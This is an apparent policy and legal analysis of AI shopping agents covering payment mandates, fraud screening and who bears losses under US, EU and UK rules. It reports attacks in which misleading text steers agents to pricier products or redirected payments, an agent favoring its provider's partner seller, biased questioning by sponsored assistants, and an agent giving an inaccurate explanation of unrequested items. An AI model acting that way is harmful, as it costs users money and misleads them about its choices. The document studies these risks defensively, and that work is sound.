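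Their third attack is harder to detect. Misleading text persuades the agent to choose a more expensive product that is genuinely on sale at the price shown. The attack worked in 73.3% of 90 scenarios on Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, and its success rate ranged from 23.3% to 73.3% across the 17 Google models tested. The rate was 41.1% for GPT-5.5 and 1.2% for Claude Opus 5, so models can resist the attack. A shop or payment company can't rely on that resistance, because it doesn't choose its customers' agents.

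Louck and colleagues compared 68 baskets produced by this attack with what the shop had displayed. The comparison rejected none of them, because every product and price was genuine. They then tried a rule that asks the user to confirm whenever the agent chooses something more expensive than the cheapest suitable product. The rule flagged all 68 baskets. They also tested it on 24 legitimate requests for a more expensive product. It interrupted the user on all 16 requests without a stated budget, but on none of the eight with one.

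They conclude that stating a budget removes the needless questions without weakening the protection. This seems too optimistic. If a $150 pair of headphones would do and the budget is $300, misleading text could lead the agent to buy a $290 pair, and the rule as described wouldn't require the agent to ask the user first. A budget is the most the user will pay, and they may still want to spend less. The rule also depends on somebody knowing the cheapest suitable alternative, and a single shop knows only its own products.

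Louck and colleagues also applied two of AP2's existing limits to manipulated purchases from 27 models. A list of permitted payees stopped all 634 payments redirected to somebody else. A maximum set at the requested price stopped all 534 inflated charges and all 567 switches to a more expensive product, but missed all 597 extras added without changing the total. These limits work only if somebody fills them in, and AP2's sample agent for purchases with the user present leaves them empty.

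### An agent that favors a seller

An agent may also choose badly because its provider profits from the choice. Riedl and Desai describe a user who wants an item for less than $500. The agent finds it for $425 and $450, and buys it for $450 because its provider has a deal with that seller. The user sees a purchase within budget and may never learn of the cheaper offer. A human agent who did this would breach the duty of loyalty, which requires an agent to act for the user's benefit.

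The favored seller knows about its deal with the provider, but it may not know that a competitor was $25 cheaper. Other sellers never see the order, and the card issuer sees a valid payment of $450. Wagman notes that OpenAI took no share of ChatGPT Wallet purchases at launch, but warns that business models change.

A provider can favor a seller without visibly changing the ranking. *Selective Elicitation as a Commercial Influence Channel* (2026) describes synthetic tests in which a shopping assistant asked users mainly about features on which the sponsored product did well. Users could answer truthfully and still get a worse recommendation, because the assistant hadn't asked about what mattered more to them. The tests show how this could happen, but they don't measure harm to real shoppers.

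Users have some defense against sponsored recommendations. *Just Ask for a Table* (2026) found that adding a short instruction to the user's request removed the effect of sponsorship in all twelve models tested, except where the sponsored product was harmful. But such an instruction helps only users who already suspect a bias, and users delegate shopping partly to avoid thinking about such things.

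### Real purchases that went wrong

The documented cases are mostly small. Riedl and Desai mention a shopping agent that bought a dozen eggs in 2025 for $31.43, including taxes and fees. They use eggs to show how much a simple instruction leaves unspecified. A user who asks for eggs presumably wants a good price, but if bird flu has made eggs expensive, the agent has to guess whether the user would rather pay more or go without.

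Eggs were also the problem in November 2026, when an investor named Matt Smith gave an agent a photo of his shopping list. Landymore (2026), in *AI Agent Can’t Explain Why It Randomly Ordered its Human Meat Proxy*, reports that the agent put four cartons of 18 eggs in the basket and that Smith checked out himself. All 72 eggs arrived. The agent first suggested that it had misread the line for eggs, but Smith pointed out that eggs weren't on his list.

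The grocer in Smith's case had better evidence of permission than most signed mandates provide, because the customer had personally completed the order. A requirement for human approval, like the one in ChatGPT Wallet, would have changed nothing. A checkout screen that highlighted items that weren't on the original list might have helped, but the agent had the list, so the agent's provider would have had to supply that warning.

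Sellers' agents make expensive mistakes too. PYMNTS's *The AI Curiosity Shop Stocks Fish, Wine and Hard Lessons* (2026) reports that Wall Street Journal journalists talked an AI agent running a shop into giving away a PlayStation 5, a live fish and the rest of its stock. The journalists knew the agent was giving away too much, but an ordinary shopper who accepts a surprising discount might not.

These incidents don't show how common wrong purchases are, because people share the absurd ones, while somebody who receives slightly unsuitable headphones probably returns or puts up with them. Good records may not settle a complaint. AP2's records can show what information each party received, but Fortune's *Google can track exactly how your agent spends your money* (2026) argues that these records don't help when an agent buys something the user didn't approve. Banks tend to treat such a purchase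 as authorized, according to an expert quoted in Kiplinger's *Who Pays When AI Orders Something You Don't Want?*.

### Mandates that record what matters to the user

Wagman proposes that mandates state the user's priorities as well as prices, timing and product details. They would also state which trade-offs the user accepts or rejects and when the agent must ask the user before acting. Wagman's example is "nothing nonrefundable without asking me". The merchant's agent, the payment provider and anyone handling a later dispute should be able to check the terms that concern them.

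Simpler rules would have prevented most of the holiday's problems. An airline's software can check a booking against the permitted dates, the number of checked bags and a requirement for refundable fares. A booking site could check the hotel's distance from the beach if the user had set a maximum. These checks only work if mandates have a standard field for each of these facts and sellers have software that reads it. The user also has to think of each rule in advance, and few people would think to forbid an agent from giving up their checked bags in a negotiation.

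Priorities and trade-offs are much harder to check by rule. A user might want a morning flight unless it costs a lot more, or accept a hotel farther from the beach if it has a pool. To check the flight choice, somebody has to decide how much "a lot more" is and find out which other flights were available when the agent chose, and the airline knows only about its own.

Software could instead judge whether a purchase fits the user's description. Louck and colleagues tried this with little success, using small language-processing models to compare the meaning of the request with the basket. When the user had asked for a kind of product rather than a particular one, any setting strict enough to catch attacks also rejected many legitimate baskets. A larger model might judge better, but it would make each payment slower and more expensive, and misleading text might influence it too.

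Translating the user's words into rules beforehand avoids judging each purchase this way, but Zhou and Zhang point out that the rules are correct only if the translation preserves the intended restriction. An agent that misunderstands a request could therefore write the error into the mandate, though the user would at least have a chance to spot it before the agent spent any money.

Richer mandates could also reveal too much to sellers. A user who would pay $100 extra for a morning flight has good reason not to tell the airline. Wagman wants sellers to be able to check the relevant terms without seeing private instructions they don't need, but doesn't explain how. AP2 already uses selective disclosure to hide a user's other approved shops and products. The same method could hide terms that don't concern a particular seller, but not terms the seller has to check.

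A company with no financial stake in the price, such as the credential provider that releases the user's payment details, could check the trade-offs instead, but it would need to see more of the basket than AP2 now shows it. Another option is to put only a fingerprint of the user's priorities in the mandate and reveal the text if there is a dispute. This would give whoever decides the dispute better evidence of what the user wanted, but it wouldn't prevent the wrong booking.

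The conditions under which an agent must ask the user are the most practical part of the proposal. An airline can check whether a fare is refundable, and a user who wants to be asked before the agent buys a nonrefundable fare reveals little about how much they would pay. Zhou and Zhang describe research in which users set reusable rules to allow an action, refuse it or ask first, depending on its consequences. Users would have to set only a few of these conditions, or they may start approving requests by reflex. Sellers might also be reluctant to receive the conditions, because a seller that ignored one would find it harder to claim that it had no notice of it.

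## Deciding whether to accept, ask the user or refuse

Most agents still order through ordinary web pages, so a shop usually has to decide about an order without seeing a signed limit. It can estimate how likely the order is to end in a dispute and can sometimes ask the user. Online shops already do much the same when they screen human customers' orders for fraud.

### How shops screen orders for fraud

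When somebody pays online, the shop's fraud software scores the order before the shop accepts it. The software checks whether it has seen the device before, whether the internet connection is near the cardholder's home, and whether the billing address matches the one the card issuer has on file. It also looks up the customer's earlier orders and disputes, and examines how the customer behaves on the site. A person buying headphones tends to read a few pages and type unevenly, while a thief testing stolen cards may paste in one number after another.

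Unusual signals aren't enough to show fraud. Someone buying a birthday present from a hotel room has an unfamiliar connection and delivery address but is usually honest. The shop therefore acts on the combined score, accepting orders that look safe, refusing those that look very risky and examining the rest.

Fraud-detection software can mistake a legitimate agent for a thief's script. Suresh, who leads work on agent purchases at the payment processor Worldpay, explains in *Agentic commerce liability is still being written* that merchants spent about fifteen years building tools to catch impostors, using clues such as typing speed and mouse movement. Older systems already block legitimate agent purchases, according to The Green Sheet (2026), a payments trade magazine.

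| Signal | What changes when an agent buys | What can replace it |
|---|---|---|
| Device and connection | Thousands of users' orders may come from one data center | A signed request that identifies the agent |
| Behavior | The agent may fill in forms instantly, or the same way every time | The agent's record of returns and disputes |
| Address | Little, if the agent uses the user's own details | Nothing needed |
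| History | The shop loses it if the agent checks out as a guest | A customer login, or a payment token tied to the user and agent |

An agent on the user's own computer keeps the familiar device and connection, but its behavior may still look odd.

Card networks are trying to supply some of the missing information. Visa's *Security and Trust* describes separate identifiers for agent purchases, which let banks apply different risk rules to them. In June, Visa (2026) announced a service for scoring agents. Suresh proposes tracking each agent's average order, return rate and chargeback rate across many merchants. Worldpay has a commercial interest in this idea, but a small shop would struggle to do it alone because it gets too few orders from each agent. If 2% of an agent's orders ended in a lost dispute, a shop with 50 orders from that agent would expect to lose only one dispute. An agent's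 good record is weak evidence about the person using it, because a thief can give a stolen card to a popular agent.

### What a shop can do with a doubtful order

A shop can accept agent orders up to a cap, say $200, and have a person confirm anything larger. The cap should apply to each customer's total over a day or a week, since an agent could otherwise split a large order into several small ones.

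The shop can also delay shipment to give the user time to object. Many card issuers alert cardholders to a charge within seconds, and a user who sees the $480 charge may contact the shop the same afternoon. If the headphones are still in the warehouse, the shop can cancel the order and lose only the sale. Delaying works badly for downloads and last-minute tickets.

In a step-up check, the user confirms the purchase. The request for confirmation has to reach the user by a route the agent doesn't control, since an agent can't vouch for its own authority. A code sent by text message is weak evidence if the agent can read the user's messages. A fingerprint check in a banking app is stronger evidence.

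Refusal avoids the loss but turns away honest customers. It is the right response when the shop knows that an order exceeds the user's limit and can't reach the user, since the shop would have little legal basis for keeping the money. Some companies refuse agents as a matter of policy. In November, United Airlines announced restrictions that also cover agents working through travel agencies and aggregators (Steele, 2026, *OpenAI rolls out ChatGPT Wallet to let Dots AI agents make purchases*).

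### How 3-D Secure asks the cardholder

3-D Secure is the card industry's standard for checking the cardholder online. During checkout, the shop's software sends the issuer details of the order and the device. The issuer may analyze up to 150 pieces of data, according to *The Payment Infrastructure Layer*, an analysis of the network rules by the law firm FBT Gibbons. If the risk looks low, the issuer authenticates the purchase without contacting the cardholder. Otherwise, it sends the cardholder a challenge, such as a one-time code or a request to approve the payment in the bank's app.

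A successful challenge usually shifts fraud losses from the merchant to the issuer, which might otherwise recover the money from the merchant through a chargeback. *3D Secure Liability Shift*, a guide from the payment company TabaPay, explains that after a successful challenge, Mastercard stops issuers from using chargeback code 4837, which covers payments the cardholder did not authorize. Visa's equivalent is code 10.4, for fraud when the merchant never handles the physical card. Mastercard's protection can apply even if the merchant only attempted authentication, but prepaid cards don't qualify.

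This protection covers fraud, so it may not help if the real cardholder complains that an agent ignored a $300 limit. When the issuer authenticates a purchase without a challenge, the user never sees the price, so the shop can be protected against a stolen card but have no evidence that the user accepted $480. A challenge normally shows the shop's name and the amount, which gives the user a chance to refuse. It usually doesn't show the product, so it wouldn't reveal that a $280 headset was the wrong kind.

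Agents often can't complete an authentication challenge. According to FBT Gibbons, the issuer's software detects a data-center address and no typing or screen activity, so it requires proof that a person is present. An agent without access to the user's phone can't supply a code or a fingerprint, so the payment times out. The standard lets a merchant or payment platform start authentication while the cardholder is away, if it can link the payment to an earlier one that the cardholder authenticated. Another option exempts some corporate purchases, but it was designed for company procurement.

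Suresh warns that current European rules on authenticating customers can stop an agent's purchase from completing. The planned replacement still assumes that a human started the purchase, according to the British Retail Consortium's *PSD3, agentic commerce and the new frontier of payment risk*.

### What the card networks' rules say about agents

Card rules traditionally divide payments into those a cardholder starts and those a merchant starts later with the cardholder's permission, such as a monthly subscription charge. Each later charge includes a reference to the first payment, which the cardholder authenticated. FBT Gibbons points out that an agent's purchase fits neither group. The user isn't present when the agent pays, and if the agent chose the shop, there may be no earlier payment to refer to.

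According to FBT Gibbons, Visa's public rules expressly covered agent transactions by April 2026. They require use of the payment token issued for the purpose and identity checks that follow Visa's specifications. Mastercard's public transaction rules didn't mention agents, which the company handled through separate programs. Goodwin's *Authorizing Agentic Payments* (2026) adds that Visa requires companies offering agent payments to register, authenticate the user's instruction, enforce the limits in that instruction and keep records.

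These rules don't settle who loses a dispute about an agent's mistake. Suresh writes that "no liability shift exists yet" for agent purchases, but also that the issuer generally carries the fraud risk when the agent authenticates properly and pays with a valid token. Both can be true if the existing protection covers stolen cards and no new protection covers misunderstood instructions. TinyFish's *When the first agent purchase gets disputed* found no public dispute code specific to agents in either network's guides. PPC Land's *Visa builds payment infrastructure for AI agents to shop on your behalf* reports that Visa is developing dispute and fraud rules for such purchases. A shop should ask its processor in writing which agent payments qualify for protection today, since the answer may depend on the card and how the agent paid.

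### When asking is worth the lost sales

The numbers in this example are invented. An agent orders the $480 headphones, and the shop can't see a spending limit. The shop paid $384 for them, so its margin is $96. If the user disputes the charge and wins, the shop loses the headphones and pays a $20 fee, for a total loss of $404. Let p be the chance of this, whether because of a stolen card or an agent that overspent.

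The average value of accepting the order, in dollars, is:

`96 × (1 − p) − 404 × p = 96 − 500p`

Now suppose that a step-up check makes 8% of buyers give up and reduces the chance of a lost dispute to 0.5% among the rest. The average value of asking is:

`0.92 × (96 − 500 × 0.005) = about 86`

Accepting is worth more than asking ($86) only when p is below about 2%. At 1%, the shop makes an average of $91 by accepting, so asking would cost it about $5 an order. At 5%, accepting makes an average of $71, so asking gains the shop about $15 an order. If the shop can't ask and has to ship at once, it should refuse when p is above 19.2%, because accepting then loses money on average.

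Waiting can be the best choice near the 2% threshold. Suppose waiting a day loses 3% of buyers but lets the shop cancel half of the orders that would have ended in a lost dispute. Waiting is then worth about 93 − 289p dollars, which is more than the value of either accepting or asking when p is between roughly 1.4% and 2.5%.

The $86 figure is too large when p is high, because thieves and users who never wanted the purchase would also drop out. If 20% of orders were bad and the check stopped all of them, only about 74% of orders would go through, and asking would be worth about $71, which is still better than refusing. But a thief who controls the user's phone can pass the check, so refusing may make sense even when the shop can ask.

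### How price, margin and returns change the answer

Both thresholds depend on the margin divided by the sum of the margin and the possible loss. The examples below use the same $20 fee and the same assumptions about asking the user.

| Sale | Margin | Loss if a dispute is lost | Ask above | Refuse above, if the shop can't ask |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $480 headphones | $96 | $404 | 2.0% | 19.2% |
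| $48 headphones, also with a 20% margin | $9.60 | $58.40 | 1.6% | 14.1% |
| $480 headphones with a 50% margin | $240 | $260 | 4.3% | 48% |
| $480 gift card with a 5% margin | $24 | $476 | 0.8% | 4.8% |
| $480 headphones that the shop gets back and resells for $200 | $96 | $204 | 3.0% | 32% |

Price has little effect on the thresholds. A $4,800 product with a 20% margin would have thresholds of 2.1% and 19.9%, almost the same as those for the $480 headphones. Expensive goods need more care mainly because they attract thieves, which raises p, and because a small shop may not be able to absorb a single large loss.

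Margin matters much more. A shop that earns $24 on a gift card needs about 20 good sales to make up for one lost dispute, while a shop with a 50% margin on headphones needs just over one. The chance of getting the goods back also matters, which is one reason to treat a gift card more strictly than headphones at the same price.

The calculation covers only the shop's money. FBT Gibbons describes x402, a protocol from the cryptocurrency company Coinbase that lets agents pay instantly in stablecoins, digital tokens meant to hold a steady value. Payments through x402 have no chargebacks, so a shop paid this way has almost no financial reason to ask the user anything. The user could still end up paying for unwanted headphones, so low dispute losses are a poor reason to skip the check.

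### Payment tokens with limits

A payment token can enforce a user's limit without the shop having to read the limit. Mastercard's *Agentic commerce standards* describes tokens that tie an agent to an individual user, and Visa ties its tokens to particular agents. A thief who copied such a token would have trouble using it through another agent. The Agentic Commerce Protocol from OpenAI and Stripe goes further. According to FBT Gibbons, its token works only for one merchant and one basket total.

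Suppose a token allows one payment of up to $300 to a headphone shop. If the agent tries to pay $480 with it, the payment fails. The shop sees a declined card and may never learn that the user set a limit, but it hasn't shipped anything.

Tokens can also work where signed mandates can't. Mastercard formats its agent tokens to fit the card fields on existing checkout forms, so merchants don't need new software, according to the payments publication Digital Transactions. If the network attached a $300 maximum to such a token, the limit would apply even on a page with no field for a spending limit. This seems the quickest way to protect users whose agents shop through ordinary web pages.

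### How ChatGPT Wallet handles a purchase

OpenAI launched ChatGPT Wallet on November 13, 2026, in partnership with American Express, Mastercard and Visa. *Introducing ChatGPT Wallet* (OpenAI, 2026) describes it as a way for agents to pay without access to the user's card details. It works through dots, OpenAI's personal agents, and is initially available to adult ChatGPT Pro subscribers in the United States with eligible American cards.

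Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI wants ChatGPT Wallet to be ‘safe and easy to use’*, describes the steps. For the headphones, they would look like this:

1. The user adds a card to the wallet, which they need to do only once.
2. The agent finds the $480 headphones and prepares the order.
3. The user reviews the item, the total and the card.
4. If the user accepts, they approve with a check such as Face ID or a fingerprint, which creates a record of what they allowed.
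5. The payment network issues a token with its own card number, security code and expiry date.
6. The agent pays the shop with the token, and the charge appears on the user's real card.

A user who had set a $300 limit would see $480 at the third step and could stop the purchase before the shop received any payment.

The shop gets a substitute card number that works in its existing checkout, and it still controls the price, delivery and returns. But an ordinary checkout form has no field for the user's approval record, so the shop would need another way to get that record if the user later disputed the charge. The shop's fraud software may also refuse the order. *ChatGPT Wallet lets agents pay without seeing your card number* (Pogorelec, 2026) reports that OpenAI, in its guide for businesses, asks them to recognize signed requests from its agents and work with their risk providers to spot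 agent purchases. OpenAI is working on the same problem with several fraud-prevention companies, including Forter.

A shop that recognizes a ChatGPT Wallet payment has good reason not to ask the user again. In the headphones example, if the user's approval has already cut the risk to 0.5%, a second check that loses another 8% of buyers would cost the shop about $5 an order even if it removed the remaining risk. It would cost about $7 an order if it left the risk unchanged.

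That reasoning holds only while OpenAI requires users to approve every purchase. OpenAI expects that users will eventually let agents buy things without approving each purchase, within limits on spending, categories or time periods. A wallet payment would then no longer show that the user had seen the $480 price. AP2 already distinguishes approval of an exact purchase from limits set in advance. Wallet payments should also show which kind of permission the user gave before OpenAI allows such purchases. Otherwise a shop might treat the two kinds as equally strong.

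### Approval every time or limits in advance

Asking the user to approve every purchase gives the shop better evidence of authorization, because the user has seen the exact total. It can also catch mistakes that a spending limit would miss, such as buying a $280 headset made for call centers. But the user has to be available, and a good price may disappear while they are asleep. Frequent requests can also lead users to approve without thinking.

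Limits set in advance work best when they cover facts that software can check, such as the amount, the shop and the date. A limit of $80 a week at one grocer saves the user from approving each order and caps the damage if the agent chooses badly, but it gives little protection against poor choices within the limit.

Combining the two rules is better than using either alone. Users could set limits for routine purchases and approve anything unusual. Goodwin recommends pausing for confirmation when the merchant, amount or payment method is unusual. Nonrefundable purchases should require confirmation too. OpenAI's requirement is still a sensible start, since shops don't yet have enough experience with its agents to know which purchases they can safely handle alone.

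The following table lists the minimum proof a seller should reasonably accept for different transactions. It is based on the reasoning above, and no court or card network prescribes it.

| Transaction | Least proof required |
|---|---|
| A cheap item that the customer can return | A payment that passes ordinary fraud screening |
| A $280 pair of headphones sent to a known customer's usual address | A customer login or a recognized agent, and a valid payment |
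| A $480 pair with no visible limit | The same, plus a step-up check if the estimated dispute risk is above about 2% |
| Any order above a limit the seller has received | The user's new approval of the exact total |
| Weekly groceries | Limits set in advance, with somebody keeping a running total |
| Gift cards and nonrefundable travel | The user's approval of the exact purchase, or a signed limit that clearly allows it |
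| A large order for a company | Current proof of the agent's authority from the company, and approval by a named person if its rules require one |
| A new delivery address after payment | Confirmation through contact details the seller already had |
| An unidentified program trying one card after another | None is enough; refuse the order |

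## Who bears the loss under present rules

Suppose the shop accepted the $480 order and shipped the headphones, but the user refuses to pay. Today's payment laws predate shopping agents, so who bears the loss depends heavily on how the agent paid. The purchase can also lead to four separate claims, and winning one doesn't settle the others.

| Claim | What decides it | Sum at stake |
|---|---|---|
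| User against card issuer | Payment regulations | Usually the full $480 |
| Issuer against merchant | The card network's chargeback rules | $480 plus a fee |
| Seller against user | Contract and agency law | The $480 price |
| User against agent provider | The provider's terms and general law | Often $180 or less |

A chargeback moves money under the network's rules, but it doesn't decide whether the user and the shop had a contract. A shop that loses a chargeback can still sue the user for the price. Few shops would sue over $480, so the result of the card dispute usually stands.

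### US credit cards

The U.S. Truth in Lending Act, implemented through a federal rule called Regulation Z, caps a cardholder's liability for unauthorized use of a credit card at $50. The Code of Federal Regulations' *§ 1026.12 Special credit card provisions* (2014) defines use as unauthorized only if the user lacked "actual, implied, or apparent authority" and the cardholder received no benefit. America's Credit Unions' *Credit Card Liability Limits, How Card Issuers Are the Big Loser* stresses that a purchase must meet both conditions to count as unauthorized.

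Because apparent authority counts, the user's private $300 limit may make no difference. The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB), a federal regulator, covers a situation close to the headphone example in its official comments on the rule. Under *Comment for 1026.12*, a cardholder who gives a card to a family member or coworker is liable if that person exceeds the authority given, unless the cardholder has told the issuer that the person may no longer use the card.

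It probably doesn't help the user that the comment is about people and software isn't a person. If a court treats the agent as the user's tool, then the user made the purchase, and unauthorized use requires that someone else made it. If the court looks to the agent's provider instead, the user gave the card to an organization, which the law counts as a person, so the comment applies.

The user has a much better case if an attacker hijacked the agent and had the headphones sent elsewhere. The comments treat a transaction that somebody initiated through fraud as unauthorized, and the user got nothing from it. The user may owe nothing, because an issuer can charge even the $50 only if it provided a way to identify whoever used the card. Typing a card number into a website doesn't meet that requirement, though using a wallet that requires a fingerprint might.

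Under the benefit condition, wearing the headphones counts as benefiting from the purchase, so a user who wants to dispute the charge should leave them in the box and offer to return them.

The leading case on a card user who exceeds limited permission is *Towers World Airways Inc. v. PHH Aviation Systems Inc.* (1991), decided by the Second Circuit, the federal appeals court in New York. PHH leased a corporate jet to Towers and gave it a credit card for fuel. Towers let the jet's chief pilot use the card, at least on flights for its own executives. He also charged about $89,000 for fuel on charter flights, although another company had agreed to pay for that fuel. Towers and PHH disagreed about what Towers had told him, but the court held that he had apparent authority either way, so Towers owed the full amount. Pilots customarily carried such cards, this one bore the jet's registration number,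 and fuel sellers had no reason to distinguish one flight from another.

A shop that never saw the $300 limit is in much the same position as those fuel sellers. But the court relied partly on the custom among pilots, and shopping agents have no custom that old. The court also left open whether lending a card for one purpose always creates apparent authority for others.

Towers also argued that the charges became unauthorized once PHH, the card issuer, learned of the pilot's limits. The Second Circuit disagreed, calling it "totally unrealistic" to make an issuer pass every cardholder's limits on to numerous merchants. Other courts had divided on this point. The court's reasoning is weaker for an issuer that receives a signed $300 limit with the payment request, since it can decline the charge without telling any merchant why. In a footnote, the court also left undecided whether the issuer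 must have reasonably believed that the card user had authority. A cardholder whose issuer saw the limit and approved $480 anyway could cite that footnote to argue that the charge was unauthorized.

Users can also lose protection by not reading their statements. In the Second Circuit's *Minskoff v. American Express Travel Related Services Company Inc* (1996), an assistant at a property company obtained American Express cards by fraud and charged more than $300,000 to them. She also screened her employer's mail and paid the bills with forged checks. American Express sent at least 28 statements listing her charges, and nobody else at the company examined them. The court held that a fraudulently obtained card carries no apparent authority at first, but that the employer's failure to examine the statements created apparent authority for later charges. American Express had to bear the charges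 on each card until the employer had had a reasonable time to read the first statement showing them, and the employer had to bear the rest.

By that reasoning, a user whose hijacked agent keeps buying things may have to pay the fourth month's charges, even if not the first month's. The risk is greatest for users who let an agent read their mail and pay their bills, because control of those two tasks kept the fraud in *Minskoff* hidden.

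Even when a charge is authorized, the user can sometimes resist paying it. Under Regulation Z, cardholders who have tried to resolve a dispute with the merchant can raise any claim or defense they have against the merchant against the card issuer as well. So if the shop read the $300 limit before accepting the order, the user can also raise that with the issuer. The right covers only the amount still unpaid when the user first complains. The purchase must also normally exceed $50 and have taken place in the user's state or within 100 miles of home. Where an online purchase takes place depends on state law, so an order from a distant shop may not qualify.

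If a user says a charge was unauthorized, the card issuer must investigate reasonably before holding the user liable. According to the CFPB comments, the issuer might compare the purchase with earlier ones, check where the goods went, and ask what the user knows about whoever used the card. In the headphone case, it would find that the purchase was made by an agent the user had connected and was delivered to the user's home.

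### US debit cards

Regulation E, which covers debit cards and other electronic transfers from consumers' accounts, seems at first to favor the user. Under the CFPB's *§ 1005.2 Definitions*, a transfer is unauthorized if someone other than the consumer made it without *actual* authority and the consumer received no benefit. An agent told to spend at most $300 has no actual authority to spend $480. The shop's reasonable belief that the agent had authority doesn't matter.

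An exception removes most of this advantage. A transfer isn't unauthorized if the consumer gave an "access device" to the person who made it, unless the consumer had already told the bank that this person's transfers were no longer authorized. An access device is a card, code or other means of access to the account. Under the official comment, a consumer is "fully liable" when a family member or coworker who was given an access device exceeds the authority granted.

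Whether an agent fits the exception depends on what the user handed over. A user who types a debit card number into the provider's app has furnished an access device to an organization, and the regulation counts organizations as persons. If a court instead treats the agent as a tool, the user made the transfer and still bears the loss.

Payment tokens give the user a better argument. Suppose the network issued the agent a token for one purchase of up to $300, and a fault let the agent pay $480 with it. The user could argue that they never furnished a means of paying $480. If a court accepted this, the user would win under Regulation E even though the shop had good reason to trust the agent. With a credit card, the same user could lose because the shop reasonably trusted the agent. PYMNTS's *Panel Weighs Who Pays When AI Agents Exceed Consumers’ Instructions* (2026) similarly reported from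 a banking conference that debit and credit cards give shoppers different grounds for a dispute.

If a thief steals the card, the user's loss depends on how quickly they report it. eCFR's *§ 1005.6 Liability of consumer for unauthorized transfers* limits the loss to $50 for users who tell the bank within two business days of learning of the theft, and to $500 for those who take longer. Suppose a user learns of the theft on Monday but doesn't report it until the following Monday, and the thief spends $480 on the Friday in between. The user may owe all $480 if the bank shows that a prompt report would have prevented the purchase. Users must also report unauthorized transfers within 60 days of the bank's sending the statement that shows them. If they miss that deadline, the regulation sets no dollar cap on their liability for later transfers that a timely report would have stopped.

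A bank may count as notified of an unauthorized transfer before the customer contacts it. Consumer Compliance Outlook's *Consumer Liability for Unauthorized Transactions Under the Electronic Fund Transfer Act* explains that the bank need only become aware of circumstances that reasonably suggest such a transfer. A bank that notices an agent behaving as if hijacked, and lets it continue, may find it hard to blame the customer for reporting late.

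### What banks' new terms change

Several large American banks have rewritten their terms to make customers responsible for what AI agents do. The Korea Daily's *AI Banking Liability* (2026) reported in November that the changes would make customers fully liable for incorrect transfers by AI assistants. *씨티은행, AI 에이전트가 해킹당해도 고객 책임…JP모건·PNC 이어 약관 고쳤다* (송, 2026) reports that Citibank treats everything an outside agent does with the access a customer has given it as the customer's own act, even if someone has hacked the agent. The article also names JPMorgan, Bank of America, PNC and Citizens.

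Wells Fargo changed its online access terms on November 24. According to the bank's summary, *We Are Updating Our Online Access Agreement* (2026), requests made through an outside AI tool "may be treated as if they came directly from you". Faisal's *Wells Fargo's New Rule* (2026) quotes the clause itself, which is firmer. Under it, the bank deems such requests authorized by the customer "without further verification". The change extends an older rule about human delegates. Under the *Online Access Agreement* (2026), in force since May, the customer was already responsible for a delegate's transactions, "including those you did not want or intend".

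Such terms can't remove a consumer's rights under Regulation E, because the Electronic Fund Transfer Act, which the regulation implements, doesn't let consumers waive its protections by contract. An agreement can lower a consumer's liability but not raise it. If a transfer by a hacked agent is unauthorized under the regulation, the bank can't change that by calling it the customer's own. The bank would have to argue that the customer furnished the access device. The terms matter more for business accounts, which Regulation E doesn't cover.

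### Company bank transfers

Article 4A of the Uniform Commercial Code, a model law that the states have enacted, usually governs the transfer when a company pays straight from its bank account. Suppose a company's agent is authorized to spend $300 on headphones but sends a seller $480.

Under section 202 of the article, which appears in Arizona's statutes as *47-4A202. Authorized and verified payment orders*, a payment counts as the company's own if the company authorized it or is bound by it under agency law. The company can bear the loss even if neither is true. If it agreed with the bank on a security procedure, the payment still counts as its own when the procedure was commercially reasonable and the bank followed it in good faith. An agent that holds the company's login and approval codes will pass the procedure every time.

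The bank must also follow the company's written instructions restricting which payments it may accept, if it receives them in time to act. A company can therefore protect itself by telling the bank to reject payments above $300 from the agent's login, because a limit given only to the agent does not bind the bank.

A judge decides whether a procedure was commercially reasonable, considering the customer's wishes and usual payments, the alternatives the bank offered, and what similar banks use. In *Choice Escrow v. BancorpSouth* (2014), a company couldn't recover $440,000 in stolen money from its bank because it had declined the bank's offer to require two people to approve each transfer. In *Patco v. People's United Bank* (2012), an appeals court found the bank's procedure unreasonable. The bank's software had rated the thieves' transfers as unusually risky, but nobody had acted on the warning.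 A company that switches off second approval so that its agent can work unattended risks having to bear the loss from a theft itself, as Choice Escrow did.

Under section 203 in the New York State Senate's *Issue and Acceptance of Payment Order*, a company can shift the loss back to the bank if it proves that the payment came neither from someone it had entrusted with payments nor from someone who gained access through a source it controlled. That could help if a thief broke into the bank, but hardly if the company's own agent sent the payment. Under section 204 in the same source, the bank must refund, with interest, a payment that doesn't bind the company. The company loses the interest if it fails to report the problem within a reasonable time, at most 90 days.

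A bank transfer has no chargeback. If the bank isn't liable, the company has to recover the money from the seller or the agent provider.

### Cards in the EU and the UK

Under Article 64 of the EU's 2015 Payment Services Directive, a payment is authorized only if the payer consented to it in the form agreed with the bank or card issuer. Most online payments also need strong customer authentication, which requires two independent proofs of identity, such as a phone and a fingerprint. The approval must be tied to the exact amount and payee. A user who approves a $480 payment this way has authorized it, regardless of what they told the agent earlier.

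The answer is less clear when the agent pays in the user's absence. A user who registered a $300 limit with the issuer hasn't consented to a $480 payment. If the user gave the limit only to the agent, the issuer will argue that it received the payment instruction in the agreed form. The directive has no rule on apparent authority, so national agency law may have to supply one. But the issuer has to prove that the payment was authorized, and a record of the card's use isn't necessarily enough.

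If the payment was unauthorized, the issuer must normally refund it by the end of the next business day. The user bears at most €50 of the loss, or all of it if they were grossly negligent. Giving an agent one's banking codes may well count as gross negligence. If the issuer didn't require strong authentication, an honest user bears none of the loss.

Article 76 may suit agents better than any of these rules, although it was written for hotel and car rental bills. It gives the payer a full refund of an *authorized* payment made through the seller if the authorization didn't specify the exact amount and the charge was more than the payer could reasonably have expected. The payer has eight weeks to request the refund. A user who allowed "up to $300" and was charged $480 seems to meet both conditions, though the issuer could argue that the agent specified the exact amount on the user's behalf.

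Britain kept similar rules after leaving the EU, with a £35 limit in place of €50. For credit cards, section 83 of the Consumer Credit Act 1974 also protects the user against purchases by anyone who isn't acting, or treated as acting, as the user's agent, so a dispute under that section again depends on apparent authority. Britain's compulsory refunds for people tricked into making bank transfers don't cover an agent's honest mistake, because they apply only to fraud.

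EU negotiators provisionally agreed in November 2025 on a Payment Services Regulation to replace much of the 2015 directive. The regulation will apply only after a transition period, so the directive still governs a purchase an agent makes in December 2026.

Many European users can undo an agent's purchase without disputing its authority. Consumers in the EU and the UK can generally cancel an online purchase of goods within 14 days and get the price back without giving a reason, though they may have to pay the return postage. This right doesn't cover flights or hotel rooms for fixed dates, where an agent's mistake is likely to cost the most. American shops can set their own return policies in most cases, so the question of authority matters more in the US.

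### Whether the dispute is about $480 or $180

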